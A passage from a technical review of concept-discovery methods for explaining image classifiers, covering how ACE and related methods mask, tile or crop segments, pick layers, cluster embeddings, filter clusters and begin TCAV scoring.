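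Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, which hides regions of an image and estimates each region's importance from the changes in the network's output, using eight different colours to fill the hidden regions. For ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important overlapped between colours barely more than random selections would. ACE uses a grey fill, which Inception-V3 conveniently receives as zero, but a zero region still creates an edge where it meets the segment, and the network's filters respond to edges.

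*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that filling the removed parts of an image with grey reduced accuracy less than filling them with black. When superpixels were removed in random order, ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 42% with grey and 35% with black across all amounts of removal. These experiments hide parts of a full picture, whereas ACE surrounds a small piece with grey, so the size of the effect may differ.

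The outline of a mask can also reveal the object beneath it. If grey covers a pair of sunglasses exactly, the grey patch still has the shape of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the main object in each picture and recorded the accuracy. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured again. The rearranged mask has the same colour and area, but its outline no longer reveals the object. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less under an object-shaped grey or black patch than under a masking method that conceals the outline. The fill colour can also cause errors. With black patches, the network often mistook prairie grouse for black grouse.

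Filling the area around a segment with grey could put a round road sign and a wheel in the same cluster, because both become discs with grey corners. SAM masks increase this risk because they follow objects closely. Superpixels have a different problem with cracks and edges. SLIC may cut along a crack, so that grey replaces the other side of it.

Magnification can create similar clusters. Small patches of fur and asphalt both become soft gradients without fine texture when strongly enlarged, so they may be clustered together because they were small. To check for this, the user can record the original size, aspect ratio and share of grey for every segment. If a cluster's segments share one of these properties but little else, the user can recompute the embeddings with a different fill colour or less enlargement and see whether the cluster still forms.

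A generative model could replace the grey with natural-looking surroundings, but given only a wheel, it may well paint a car around it, and the embedding would then describe the car. Retraining the classifier on images with missing regions makes it less sensitive to the fill, as Jain and colleagues showed for ResNet-50, but the retrained network is no longer the one the user wanted to explain.

### Tiling square patches

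SPACE avoids both enlargement and grey padding. It divides each image into a grid of $n_s$ by $n_s$ squares and uses a saliency map to select some. It then repeats each selected square $n_s$ times across and $n_s$ times down, which fills an image of the original size. In a 900 by 900 pixel image with $n_s = 9$, each square measures 100 by 100 pixels and appears 81 times. A pinhole in the metal that is 4 pixels wide stays 4 pixels wide in every copy.

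The argument for tiling is based on how convolution works. A filter that responds to a small hole may not respond to the same hole at nine times the size, unless the training or the architecture makes the network insensitive to scale. Each activation also depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. Posada-Moreno and colleagues reason that if a tile is larger than the receptive field needed to represent the relevant feature, the feature will produce much the same activations in the tiled image as in the original.

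This condition is hard to meet in deep layers. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), a study of how concepts develop from layer to layer, reports that the receptive field in ResNet-50 is 43 pixels wide after the first of four groups of layers, 99 after the second and 435 after the fourth. The last is wider than the 224-pixel images that such networks often receive. A 70-pixel tile is therefore large enough only for the first group. Deeper activations combine several copies of the tile and the seams between them. Posada-Moreno and colleagues take their embeddings from the layer just before the output, where the activations can draw on the whole tiled image. The network may need only a small region to detect a pinhole, in which case tiling can still work, and SPACE did find pinholes in castings where ACE did not.

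The seams are the most visible flaw. Brightness can jump along a straight line where the right edge of one copy meets the left edge of the next, and these lines form a regular grid. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that inspection models rely on local features of a part and are unlikely to respond to such lines, especially if their training included random crops or mixtures of images. They advise against SPACE when the dataset already contains features that resemble the seams, so it would be a poor choice for a classifier of woven fabric or floor tiles.

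Tiling also removes information about how many times a feature occurs and where. One pinhole becomes 81 evenly spaced pinholes, so the embedding cannot show whether the network responds to there being only one, or to its position near the rim. A feature larger than the patch never appears whole, so the user has to choose $n_s$ with the expected size of the features in mind.

### Passing the mask through the network

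Layer masking leaves the segment at its original size and position. Instead of changing the picture once, it tells every layer which cells to ignore. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed it for convolutional networks with two aims: the output should not depend on the hidden pixels, and it should not depend on the shape of the mask either. At each convolutional or pooling layer with a filter of $k$ by $k$ cells, the method does the following:

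1. It sets all cells outside the mask to zero, then fills a band around the segment. Each empty cell next to the edge takes the average of its filled neighbours, so a cell beside values of 90, 96 and 102 becomes 96. The filling repeats outwards until the band is $k$ cells wide.
2. It applies the layer as usual.
3. It computes a new mask for the next layer, which includes every output cell whose filter window touched at least one cell of the old mask.

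In symbols, a layer $g_k$ that received only an input $x$ now receives the input together with a mask $m$, and returns both:

$$g_{k,m}(x, m) = \big(g_k(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Pad}_k$ is the filling in the first step, and $\mathrm{MaxPool}_k$ takes the largest mask value in each window, which is 1 if any cell in the window belongs to the segment.

The first and third steps solve a problem at the segment's edge. If the method discarded every window that overlapped the hidden area, the segment would lose a strip at each layer and soon vanish. If it kept those windows but left zeros outside the segment, the sudden drop would activate the filters that detect edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi show that in ResNet-50, zeros outside the mask produce a line of strong activations along its border. The filled band replaces the drop with a gradual continuation of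 the segment's own colours.

Many networks end by averaging each channel over the whole grid, which would make the average for a small segment too low. Layer masking instead divides by the number of cells in the mask. Suppose a segment covers 10 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, its activations add up to 20, and the other cells are zero. The ordinary average is 20/49, or about 0.4, while the masked average is 20/10 = 2.

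When superpixels were removed at random, average accuracy was 54% with layer masking, compared with 42% with grey. ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of images correctly when half of each image was removed in small squares. Accuracy also depended less on the outline of the hidden object with layer masking than with grey or black.

The method needs a masked version of every type of layer in the network. It also gets little information from small segments. ResNet-50's last grid has one cell for every 32 pixels of width, so a segment 30 pixels across covers only one or two cells in each direction. Because the method doesn't enlarge segments, it may put a nearby wheel and a distant one in different clusters.

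Vision transformers allow a simpler solution because they divide an image into square tokens and process them as a set. Jain and colleagues drop the tokens that belong to the hidden area, so no fill colour is needed. However, the squares are commonly 16 pixels wide, so a superpixel 33 pixels wide is reduced to a handful of them with a stepped border.

### HU-MCD's changes at the edge of the mask

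Grobrügge and colleagues use layer masking in HU-MCD but start it one layer later. The first convolutional layer receives the unmasked image, and masking begins with its output. ResNet-50's first layer has 7-by-7-pixel filters, so a window that overlaps the segment by one pixel reaches six pixels beyond its edge. Activations near the border therefore also depend on a narrow band of the real surroundings.

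Their reason is that the original padding can erase shape. When SAM cuts out a tyre exactly along its edge, the padding extends the black rubber outwards, leaving a patch of black with no visible edge. If the segment keeps a little of the real background, the first layer can detect the boundary between tyre and road.

This reverses part of what Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted, but the two uses differ. When a method hides an object to test how the network performs without it, the outline reveals what is missing, whereas the outline of an object shown alone is part of what the method is showing. Background masks are a problem because they also have outlines. The sky around an aeroplane has an aeroplane-shaped hole, and a band of real pixels along the edge of that hole reveals part of the plane.

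To limit this, HU-MCD shrinks a mask by the width of the filter if the mask covers more than 25% of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that limit is the area of a square with 112-pixel sides. The method uses large size as a rough sign that a mask shows background, and Grobrügge and colleagues concede that the rule is not flawless. A zebra that fills half the frame loses its outer edge as if it were background, while a small patch of sky between a van's mirror and its door keeps its band and may pick up the outline of the mirror. The band can also bring in neighbouring material. Most tyres touch the road, so most tyre segments will include a thin line of asphalt.

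### Cropping the box with its surroundings

The simplest way to avoid artificial pixels is to cut out the segment's bounding box and keep whatever else lies inside it. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues do this in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, with a method called ABC. They also avoid resizing the crops. Making every crop square, they point out, might put upright and sideways pictures of the same thing in different clusters. Convolutions accept images of any size, and a network's fixed input size usually comes from its final layers. They use a version of the network without that restriction and average each channel over all positions, so every crop yields a vector of the same length.

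The averaging also removes the position of a feature within the crop. SPACE instead flattens the grid of activations into one long vector, as described earlier for TCAV. A scratch on the left of one patch then changes different entries from the same scratch on the right of another, so the two patches can look less alike than they are.

Cropping replaces the grey corners with real background. For a wheel, about a fifth of the box shows road and bodywork. For a snake lying diagonally across the picture, most of the box may be sand. Prasse and colleagues, who also crop boxes, note that the background influences the embedding. If wheels always appear next to asphalt, the cluster represents both wheels and asphalt. Grey corners take up the same share of the box but contain no asphalt.

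The choice therefore depends on which error would do more harm. Boxes that keep the real surroundings are closest to the network's training images, so the activations are likely to be more normal. Layer masking removes most of the setting, so it is better for testing whether the object or its setting matters. Tiling suits small defects seen from a fixed camera. ACE's way of preparing segments is still the easiest to apply to an unfamiliar network, and enlarging the segments sometimes helps with photographs taken from varied viewpoints.

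### Which layer to use

Ghorbani and colleagues compared distances between embeddings in several layers of Inception-V3. Earlier layers are better at grouping textures and colours, and later layers are better at grouping objects. The researchers chose "mixed_8", the ninth of eleven similar blocks, as the best compromise for segments that range from patches of hide to whole car windows.

Similar layer names can refer to different depths in different networks. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool built around ACE for people without expertise in machine learning. It explains GoogleNet and uses the layer "mixed4c" by default, though users can choose another. This layer is the fifth of nine blocks, near the middle of the network, whereas "mixed_8" is near the end of Inception-V3. The example command for zebras in *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues,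 2019), the code released with the method, also uses GoogleNet and "mixed4c". Running that command unchanged therefore does not reproduce the setup in the paper, and the resulting concepts may lean more towards texture.

Other methods choose layers close to the output. SPACE uses the last layer before the class scores, to capture what matters most for the final decision. Bianchi and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it can represent more complex ideas and, being near the output, gives more accurate estimates of importance. HU-MCD chooses a late layer because it divides a class score exactly among the concepts, which works only if all the operations after that layer are linear.

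Late layers also have a drawback, because by that stage the network has begun to discard distinctions that the class decision does not need. *VCC* shows how far this loss can go in ResNet-50. The method segments the activations of each layer, rather than segmenting the image by colour, and then clusters the segments. The table gives its results beside the size of ACE's segments.

| Group of layers in ResNet-50 | Width of receptive field (pixels) | ACE segment, share of image | VCC segment, share of image | VCC concepts found, on average |
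|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 10.4 |
| Second | 99 | 2.0% | 11.9% | 8.0 |
| Third | 211 | 1.9% | 23.9% | 5.1 |
| Fourth | 435 | 2.1% | 47.9% | 3.0 |

At the last group, about three concepts remain, and they mostly separate the main object from its background. The decline is probably due in part to segment size, since pieces that cover half the image cannot show many different things. ACE's segments stay at about 2% of the image whichever layer the user picks, so late layers can still receive small textures. But a layer that normally responds to half a picture may respond to a small patch of hide in a way that is hard to interpret.

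If a user suspects that the classifier relies on texture, colour or small marks, a middle layer is the better place to start. For parts and objects, a later layer is better. A user who doesn't know what to expect can run the clustering at both, because the embeddings take little computation once the segments exist.

### The explained network or another one?

The embeddings can come from a network other than the classifier under study. Prasse and colleagues embed image regions with CLIP, and ConceptScope uses CLIP to embed whole images. CLIP was trained on a broad range of captioned pictures, so clusters of its embeddings often match categories that people would name.

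Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier research showing that distances in the late layers of networks trained on large collections such as ImageNet agree well with human judgements of similarity. They therefore used Inception-V3, the classifier they wanted to explain, to measure how similar the segments were, instead of having a person sort them by eye. This suits a network trained on a thousand kinds of everyday object, but it can fail for a classifier trained on a few hundred pictures of metal castings. Such a network may miss differences that are obvious to people and separate surfaces that look identical to them.

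Embeddings from the explained network show which segments that network represents similarly. A strange cluster may therefore reveal something about the network, although it can also come from poor segmentation or clustering. CLIP embeddings instead show which recognisable things recur in the images. For example, they might group all wheels together even if the classifier responds only to wheels with steel rims. A CAV would then be trained on a mix of relevant and irrelevant examples, and its score could be too low or too unstable to count. The user might conclude that wheels are unimportant, even though one kind affects the classifier's output.

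It is hard to predict how much the two sets of concepts differ. *VCC* compared two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one as part of CLIP. The average number of concepts was similar throughout, at 10.4 and 11.1 after the first group of layers and 3.0 and 2.4 after the last. These counts do not show whether the concepts were the same.

A classifier's own embeddings should be the default for explaining it. CLIP is useful beforehand for checking what the discovery images contain, or afterwards for suggesting names for the clusters. If the classifier's clusters make no sense to anyone, clustering the same segments with CLIP can help to find out why. If this gives clear groups, the segments are probably good enough, and the problem is probably in the classifier's representation or the choice of layer.

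## Clustering the segments and discarding weak clusters

Once every segment has an embedding, ACE uses k-means to sort the segments into clusters that can serve as concept datasets. Unlike SLIC, which adapts the same algorithm, ordinary k-means compares every segment with the centre of every cluster.

### How k-means groups the segments

Write $a_i$ for the embedding of segment $i$. For a chosen number of clusters $K$, k-means tries to find clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ that make this total as small as possible:

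$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, which is the average embedding of its segments, and the double bars stand for straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks $K$ starting centres, for example the embeddings of $K$ random segments.
2. It assigns every segment to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the segments now assigned to it.
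4. It repeats the assignment and the averaging until no segment changes cluster.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, four segments have the values 1, 2, 9 and 11, and $K$ is 2. If the starting centres are 1 and 2, the first round puts 1 in one cluster and 2, 9 and 11 in the other, so the second centre moves to about 7.3. The 2 is now nearer to the first centre and changes cluster. The centres settle at 1.5 and 10, and the total squared distance from the values to their centres is 2.5.

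No round can increase the total, so the algorithm always stops. It may not stop at the best division, and different starting centres can give different clusters. K-means also puts every segment in a cluster. A segment that shows half a bumper and half a hedge joins the nearest cluster, however far away the centre is, so ACE needs a second stage to clean up the clusters.

### ACE's filtering rules

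Ghorbani and colleagues use k-means to group the segments into 25 clusters. In each cluster, they keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre and discard the rest. They reason that a segment unlike the others in its cluster is either meaningless or shows a concept too uncommon in the class to form its own cluster.

They then remove whole clusters that draw on too few images or contain too few segments. One picture with a lot of grass, for instance, can produce enough similar segments to form a cluster, even though grass is not common in pictures of the class. A cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

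- Its segments come from more than half of the discovery images. With 50 images, that means at least 26.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images. With 50 images, that means at least 13 images and 51 segments.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images. With 50 images, that means at least 101 segments.

The table applies these thresholds to three invented clusters from 50 pictures of police vans.

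| Invented cluster | Segments | Images | 26 or more images | 13 or more images and 51 or more segments | 101 or more segments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 90 | 41 | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Roof ladders | 62 | 14 | No | Yes | No | Kept |
| One large lawn | 70 | 1 | No | No | No | Removed |

The lawn cluster is discarded, as intended. But if two pictures contained such a lawn, their 140 segments would pass on size alone, because the 101-segment condition doesn't depend on how many images the segments come from.

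The rules for discarding weak clusters remove fewer segments than the limit of 40 segments per cluster does. ACE's three SLIC runs produce at most 7,250 segments from 50 images, or an average of 290 in each of the 25 clusters. The limit leaves at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments, about 14% of the 7,250. A cluster of 290 segments is almost three times as large as the 101-segment condition requires, so it passes, and the limit then removes 250 of its segments.

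Most clusters survived when Huang and colleagues ran ConceptExplainer, the interactive tool built around ACE, on 143 ImageNet classes. With 10 clusters per class, they obtained 1,211 of a possible 1,430 concepts, or about 8.5 per class.

The paper describes the 40-segment limit before the rules for discarding clusters, but the size thresholds of more than 50 and more than 100 segments must apply before trimming, since a trimmed cluster has at most 40. The image counts could apply at either stage. Suppose a cluster has 120 segments from 30 images, but the 40 nearest to its centre come from only eight images, perhaps because several people photographed the same van. The full cluster would pass, but its concept dataset would mostly show that van. Counting the images again after trimming would reveal this.

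The released code may use different limits. Ghorbani and colleagues' example command sets `min_imgs` to 30 and `max_imgs` to 50, and the instructions do not explain either setting. Judging by their names, these appear to be the smallest and largest number of segments in a concept. If so, a concept dataset could contain 50 segments instead of 40, and the code would discard a cluster of 28 segments from 28 images that the paper's rules would keep. Anyone publishing results from ACE should therefore state which limits they used.

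In HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues use a simpler rule, counting a cluster as a concept if it has more than 50 segments. They cite ACE for this threshold, but in ACE 50 was the number of discovery images, and a cluster just above that size also had to draw on at least a quarter of them. HU-MCD uses 400 images per class, so a feature that appears in one in seven images can pass. The rule is therefore more likely to keep uncommon concepts, but it can also keep a cluster whose segments come from only a few unusual images.

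### Clustering without a fixed number of clusters

K-means works best when the clusters are compact, roughly round and similar in spread, and when $K$ matches their number. Embeddings may meet none of these conditions. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried affinity propagation and DBSCAN, neither of which requires choosing $K$ in advance.

Affinity propagation selects a real segment, called an exemplar, to represent each cluster. It keeps two scores for every pair of segments: how well one would represent the other compared with rival candidates, and how much support that candidate has from the remaining segments. It updates the scores in turn until the exemplars stop changing. A reader can look at an exemplar but not at a k-means centre, which is an average of embeddings and corresponds to no actual picture. In the ACE trials, affinity propagation usually produced 30 to 70 clusters, which the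 researchers had to merge with a further round of clustering.

DBSCAN finds dense regions of segments. A segment is a core point if enough other segments lie within a set distance of it. The algorithm joins neighbouring core points into clusters, adds any other segments within that distance of a core point, and labels the rest as noise. Labelling noise is useful here because it removes odd segments during clustering instead of afterwards. But one distance has to work for every concept. Asphalt segments may lie close together while wheels, which vary more, lie further apart. If the distance is short enough to separate asphalt from grey walls, DBSCAN could label most wheels as noise.

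Ghorbani and colleagues obtained their best results from k-means followed by trimming and the three rules. They do not report how they judged the results, so their choice is only weak evidence that other algorithms would do worse on a different network or kind of image.

SPACE, the method for factory inspection, uses OPTICS, which extends DBSCAN to clusters of different densities. OPTICS visits the segments one after another, always moving to the one that is easiest to reach from those already visited, and records the distance of each step. On a plot of these distances, a dense cluster appears as a deep valley and a looser one as a shallow valley. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose OPTICS to avoid assuming the shape, density or number of the clusters.

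Before clustering, SPACE uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each embedding to 30 numbers. A flattened embedding from ResNet-50's last grid, which has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, has 100,352 entries. PCA replaces the original axes with new ones, ordered from most to least variation among the embeddings, and SPACE keeps the first 30. This makes the clustering faster and removes redundant entries and noise. SPACE then measures the distance between two segments by adding up the absolute differences between their 30 numbers (the Manhattan distance).

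PCA can drop the direction that distinguishes a small defect, because a defect visible in only a few segments contributes little to the total variation. SPACE reduces this risk by first selecting patches with a saliency map, which removes much of the uniform background. Density-based methods can also join two concepts through a chain of intermediate segments. If some segments show a wheel, some show a wheel with a strip of road, and others show mostly road, there may be no gap between wheels and asphalt. K-means would still split such a chain somewhere.

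Hierarchical clustering usually builds a tree by starting with each segment as its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until only one is left. The user can then cut the tree at any height, for example to see "vehicle parts" at one level and "wheels" and "windows" at the next. One run builds the whole tree, whereas k-means has to start again for each $K$. However, hierarchical clustering has to compare many pairs of segments. An ordinary computer can handle the roughly 26 million pairs from 7,250 segments, but pooling 100 classes of this size would give about 263 billion. A bad early merge also stays in the tree.

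Hierarchical clustering is therefore often more convenient for refining a smaller set of clusters. Huang and colleagues offer both it and k-means for grouping finished concepts from different classes, which can put a snowy background found for huskies in the same group as one found for wolves.

### Clustering by subspace

K-means groups two segments when their embeddings are close. An alternative is to group them when their embeddings combine the same few directions. Suppose a layer has two activations, and three segments have the embeddings (1, 2), (3, 6) and (2, 1). The distance from (1, 2) to (2, 1) is 1.4, while the distance from (1, 2) to (3, 6) is 4.5, so k-means tends to pair (1, 2) with (2, 1). But (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so those two vectors point in the same direction. If their segments show the same pattern, one faintly and the other strongly, they belong in one cluster and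 (2, 1) belongs in another.

Sparse subspace clustering uses this idea and extends it from single directions to planes and larger subspaces. SSCCD and its successor MCD apply it to the vectors in the network's activation grid, and HU-MCD applies it to embeddings of SAM segments. Vielhaben and colleagues describe these steps for SSCCD:

1. Write each vector as a weighted sum of other vectors, $a_j \approx \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}\, a_i$, with as many of the weights $c_{ij}$ as possible equal to zero. A vector that lies in a subspace with others should need only a few of them.
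2. Remove outliers, which are vectors whose weights add up to an unusually large amount in absolute size, and compute the weights again.
3. Use $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$ as the similarity between vectors $i$ and $j$, and apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep enough directions to describe it. These directions span the concept's subspace.

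The main argument for subspaces is that one concept can vary in several ways. In the basketball class, SSCCD found shirts as a single concept. When Vielhaben and colleagues instead applied PCA directly to the activations, which allows only one direction per concept, shirts of different colours were split into separate concepts and the ball did not appear as a concept. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) adds that k-means isn't designed to find linear subspaces. This matters near the output, where the remaining layers often only add up activations with fixed weights.

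SSCCD also criticises ACE for discarding segments and clusters by rules of thumb, but does not avoid this entirely. It places the outlier cut-off at the 75th percentile, a value chosen by experiment, which removes about a quarter of the vectors. That is much less than ACE's 86%, but it could still remove a rare feature.

Finding the weights also takes a lot of computation. With $n$ vectors, there are up to $n^2$ weights, or 64 million for 8,000 segments. The original algorithm does not scale to large datasets, so SSCCD uses a faster version and a random sample of vectors. Concepts that follow the network's geometry can also be hard for people to distinguish. Grobrügge and colleagues found that participants could recognise MCD's concepts individually but struggled to tell them apart, because the concepts for a class were often very similar.

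### Choosing the number of clusters

The choice of $K$ needs a justification other than the k-means total, because the best possible total only falls as $K$ grows. For the values 1, 2, 9 and 11, the best total is 2.5 with two clusters, 0.5 with three and zero with four.

The simplest approach is to use a fixed number of clusters. ACE uses 25 and ConceptExplainer uses 10 by default. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) also extracted 10 concepts per class for an experiment with human participants. A fixed number is easy to repeat and treats all classes alike, but a street scene probably contains more kinds of thing than a picture of a frog on a leaf. The number of segments also matters. For their detailed comparisons, Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ACE with 10 clusters when using 15 superpixels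 per image and 25 clusters when using 50 or 200, because fewer segments usually gave fewer usable concepts.

The user can adapt $K$ to the class by trying several values, looking at the clusters and keeping the value that gives the clearest ones. Bianchi and colleagues object that this does not scale to large datasets, because somebody has to inspect every class. It also introduces a bias, because a person who adjusts $K$ until every cluster looks sensible may get an explanation that fits their expectations better than it fits the network.

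HU-MCD sets $K$ to the average number of segments per image in the class. In the experiments, $K$ ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. A class of 400 images with an average of 20 segments each has 8,000 segments to divide among 20 clusters, so the average cluster contains 400 segments, or one per image. The rule fits a class in which every image shows each concept once. Two visible wheels on every van raise $K$ without adding a concept. When backgrounds differ between images, the class contains more concepts than any one image, so $K$ can be too low.

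The rule would not suit ACE's superpixels, because the user fixes their number in advance and $K$ would be about 145 for every class.

Some programs search for a suitable number of concepts. In ABC, Bianchi and colleagues try different numbers, between 7 and 20 in their experiments. They measure each concept's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the 50 image patches that express it most strongly, and choose the number that gives the highest average coherence. After removing noisy concepts and merging similar ones, they had 4 to 12 per class. SSCCD can set the number from the largest gap between the eigenvalues of a matrix that spectral clustering builds from the similarities. If the data fell into five groups with no links between them, five of these eigenvalues would be zero. In their experiments, however, Vielhaben and colleagues set the number to five.

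The silhouette score is a more general measure. For one item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and ranges from −1 to 1. With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, it is 0.6, which means the item sits fairly well in its cluster. ConceptExplainer uses the number of clusters with the best score when it groups concepts from different classes, although its default of 10 clusters of segments per class does not come from this calculation.

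All these automatic measures reward compact and well-separated clusters in the network's activation space. A high score does not show that people would see one idea in each cluster or that the classifier uses that idea. For ACE, it makes sense to start with too many clusters, because a reader can merge two clusters of wheels but would have to run the clustering again to split one that mixes wheels with road signs.

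### Duplicate, mixed and missing concepts

A $K$ that is too large tends to produce duplicate concepts. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. K-means often splits a large, varied group because this reduces the total distance between segments and their cluster centres. ACE's three segment sizes may add to the problem, because the same patch of water enters the clustering at three magnifications.

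Duplicates can distort a short list of results. If a figure shows the four most important concepts for ocean liners and three are kinds of water, only one can be a feature of the ship. To detect duplicates, the user can compare the clusters' CAVs. ABC offers to merge two concepts when the cosine similarity of their CAVs is above 0.85. Using this threshold, Bianchi and colleagues merged two "volcano" concepts that both showed clouds and smoke. For traffic lights, the most similar pair showed the lights' housings at different levels of zoom.

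Merging clusters can also hide differences in how the network treats them. Smoke from a crater, unlike ordinary cloud, is a reason to call a mountain a volcano, so a user may want to know whether the network distinguishes the two. Ghorbani and colleagues leave the same question open for their ocean surfaces. It is safer to score the clusters separately before merging them, and to keep the originals.

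Mixed clusters hold segments with different meanings. They are more likely when $K$ is too small, when segments contain several things, or when the chosen layer represents different things similarly. The signs are a low average similarity between members and pictures that nobody can describe with one phrase. ABC removes concepts whose average similarity is below 0.5, a threshold chosen by looking at examples. In one "volcano" case, this removed a concept whose meaning was hard to identify.

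Ghorbani and colleagues report that incoherent concepts were rare and never among the five most important in the 100 classes they studied. But they used ImageNet classes and a network trained on them, which are favourable conditions. On pictures of cracked concrete, Posada-Moreno and colleagues found that ACE produced mixed concepts with inconsistent scores. They say that outliers and irrelevant background can disturb k-means. In their comparison, however, they also changed how the program cut and prepared the segments, so clustering may not be the main cause.

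ACE's trimming can hide the fact that a cluster mixes two concepts. Suppose a cluster contains 200 wheels and 90 round road signs. Its centre lies closer to the wheels, so the 40 segments nearest the centre, which ACE keeps, may all be wheels. The concept dataset would then look clean, and the explanation would omit the road signs. Looking at a random sample of the untrimmed cluster, or at the segments furthest from its centre, would reveal them.

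Clustering the members of a mixed cluster again may separate its concepts, but not if the layer has already merged them. For this case, Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, collect the images that contain the unclear concept, take their activations from an earlier layer and divide those into sub-concepts. Repeating this as often as needed produces a hierarchy of concepts for the class.

The most serious loss is a rare feature that strongly affects the classifier. ACE's rules measure how common a feature is, and ACE applies them before computing any TCAV scores. Suppose eight of 50 images carry a photo agency's watermark, and each yields three segments that show it. The cluster fails every condition because its 24 segments are too few and come from too few images. Yet 24 examples would be enough for TCAV, and the watermark might decide the prediction whenever it appears.

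Someone looking for the cause of particular errors should therefore score the rejected clusters too. They could also use only misclassified pictures as discovery images, because a feature that causes the errors is likely to be common among them.

### Letting a patch belong to several concepts

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, but a segment can show a tyre and the road beneath it. Matrix factorisation describes such a segment as part tyre and part road. ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this with the activations of whole images. Each position in the network's last activation grid supplies one row of a matrix $V$, with a column for every channel. ICE approximates this matrix by the product of two smaller ones:

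$$V = SP + U, \qquad \min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \lVert V - SP \rVert_F$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space. Each row of $S$ gives the amount of every concept at one position, and $U$ contains what the concepts do not reproduce. The norm marked $F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because no entry of $S$ or $P$ may be negative, which means that concepts can only add to one another.

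Suppose a tyre concept has the activations (4, 0, 2) and an asphalt concept has (0, 3, 1). A position that combines half the tyre pattern with the full asphalt pattern has the activations (2, 3, 2). NMF can describe this position exactly, as 0.5 of the tyre pattern plus 1 of the asphalt pattern. If the two patterns were k-means centres instead, the position would lie 3.6 from tyre and 2.2 from asphalt, so k-means would assign it to asphalt alone and leave out the remainder (2, 0, 1), which is the half tyre pattern.

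Zhang and colleagues point out that clustering is a restricted kind of factorisation, in which each row of $S$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. They add that clustering can produce near-duplicates because two clusters may lie in the same direction from the origin, one with weak activations and one with strong ones. K-means treats them as two concepts, whereas NMF can represent both as different amounts of one direction.

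CRAFT applies NMF to square crops instead of grid positions. Fel and colleagues average the activations over each crop and stack the results in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. They then approximate $A$ by $UW^{\mathsf{T}}$. Here $W$ holds the concepts and $U$ holds their amounts, so $U$ means something different from the remainder in ICE. Crop $i$ becomes a sum over the concepts:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} U_{ij}\, W_j^{\mathsf{T}}$$

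A crop with a wheel, some bodywork and a little road can therefore have substantial amounts of three concepts. For a new image, the program keeps $W$ fixed and computes only the amounts, so the concepts stay the same from image to image.

Fel and colleagues also object to ACE's outlier removal, because they are concerned about how much information it loses. Zhang and colleagues share the objection and identify two losses, the segments that ACE discards and the distance between each remaining segment and its cluster centre. The objection is strong, although it does not mean that the concepts ACE keeps are wrong. A wheel cluster can still consist of wheels after ACE has discarded 86% of the segments. But ACE gives the user no way to tell whether the discarded segments mattered to the classifier.

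ICE can measure the loss by multiplying $S$ by $P$ to rebuild the activations, passing them through the rest of the network and comparing the prediction with the original one. If the prediction hardly changes, the concepts have captured most of what the network needed from that layer. MCD and HU-MCD account for the missing part by treating everything outside the concepts' subspaces as one extra component, which together with the concepts reproduces the full activations.

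Factorisation also has drawbacks. NMF needs non-negative activations, which many convolutional networks provide but other models may not. The user still has to choose the number of concepts, and Bianchi and colleagues note that adding one can change all the others. Increasing the number in an NMF from 10 to 11 may therefore replace a clear wheel concept rather than just add a new one.

NMF also does not produce concept datasets directly, because every patch can contain a little of every concept. To build a dataset for a concept, ABC takes the 50 patches that contain the most of it. The same patch can appear in two datasets, and these extreme examples may look more uniform than the concept really is. NMF uses all the patches, but the reader still judges each concept from a small selection.

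## Scoring the concept datasets for a class

ACE computes a TCAV score for each concept dataset that remains after clustering. The score is the share of the class's images for which a small move along the dataset's CAV raises the class score. A single TCAV score is unreliable because the CAV depends on which random images the program used for contrast.

### From one cluster to a tested score

The usual procedure for one cluster is:

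1. Draw a random set and train a CAV for the cluster's segments against it.
2. Compute the TCAV score with that CAV on images of the class.
3. Repeat both steps with new random sets and average the scores.
4. Train a control group of CAVs, each of which separates one random set from another, and compute their TCAV scores too.
5. Compare the two groups of scores with a two-sided t-test, and reject the cluster if they don't differ reliably.

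The t-test divides the gap between the two averages by the uncertainty that comes from the spread of the scores. In Welch's version, which lets the two groups have different spreads, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}}$$

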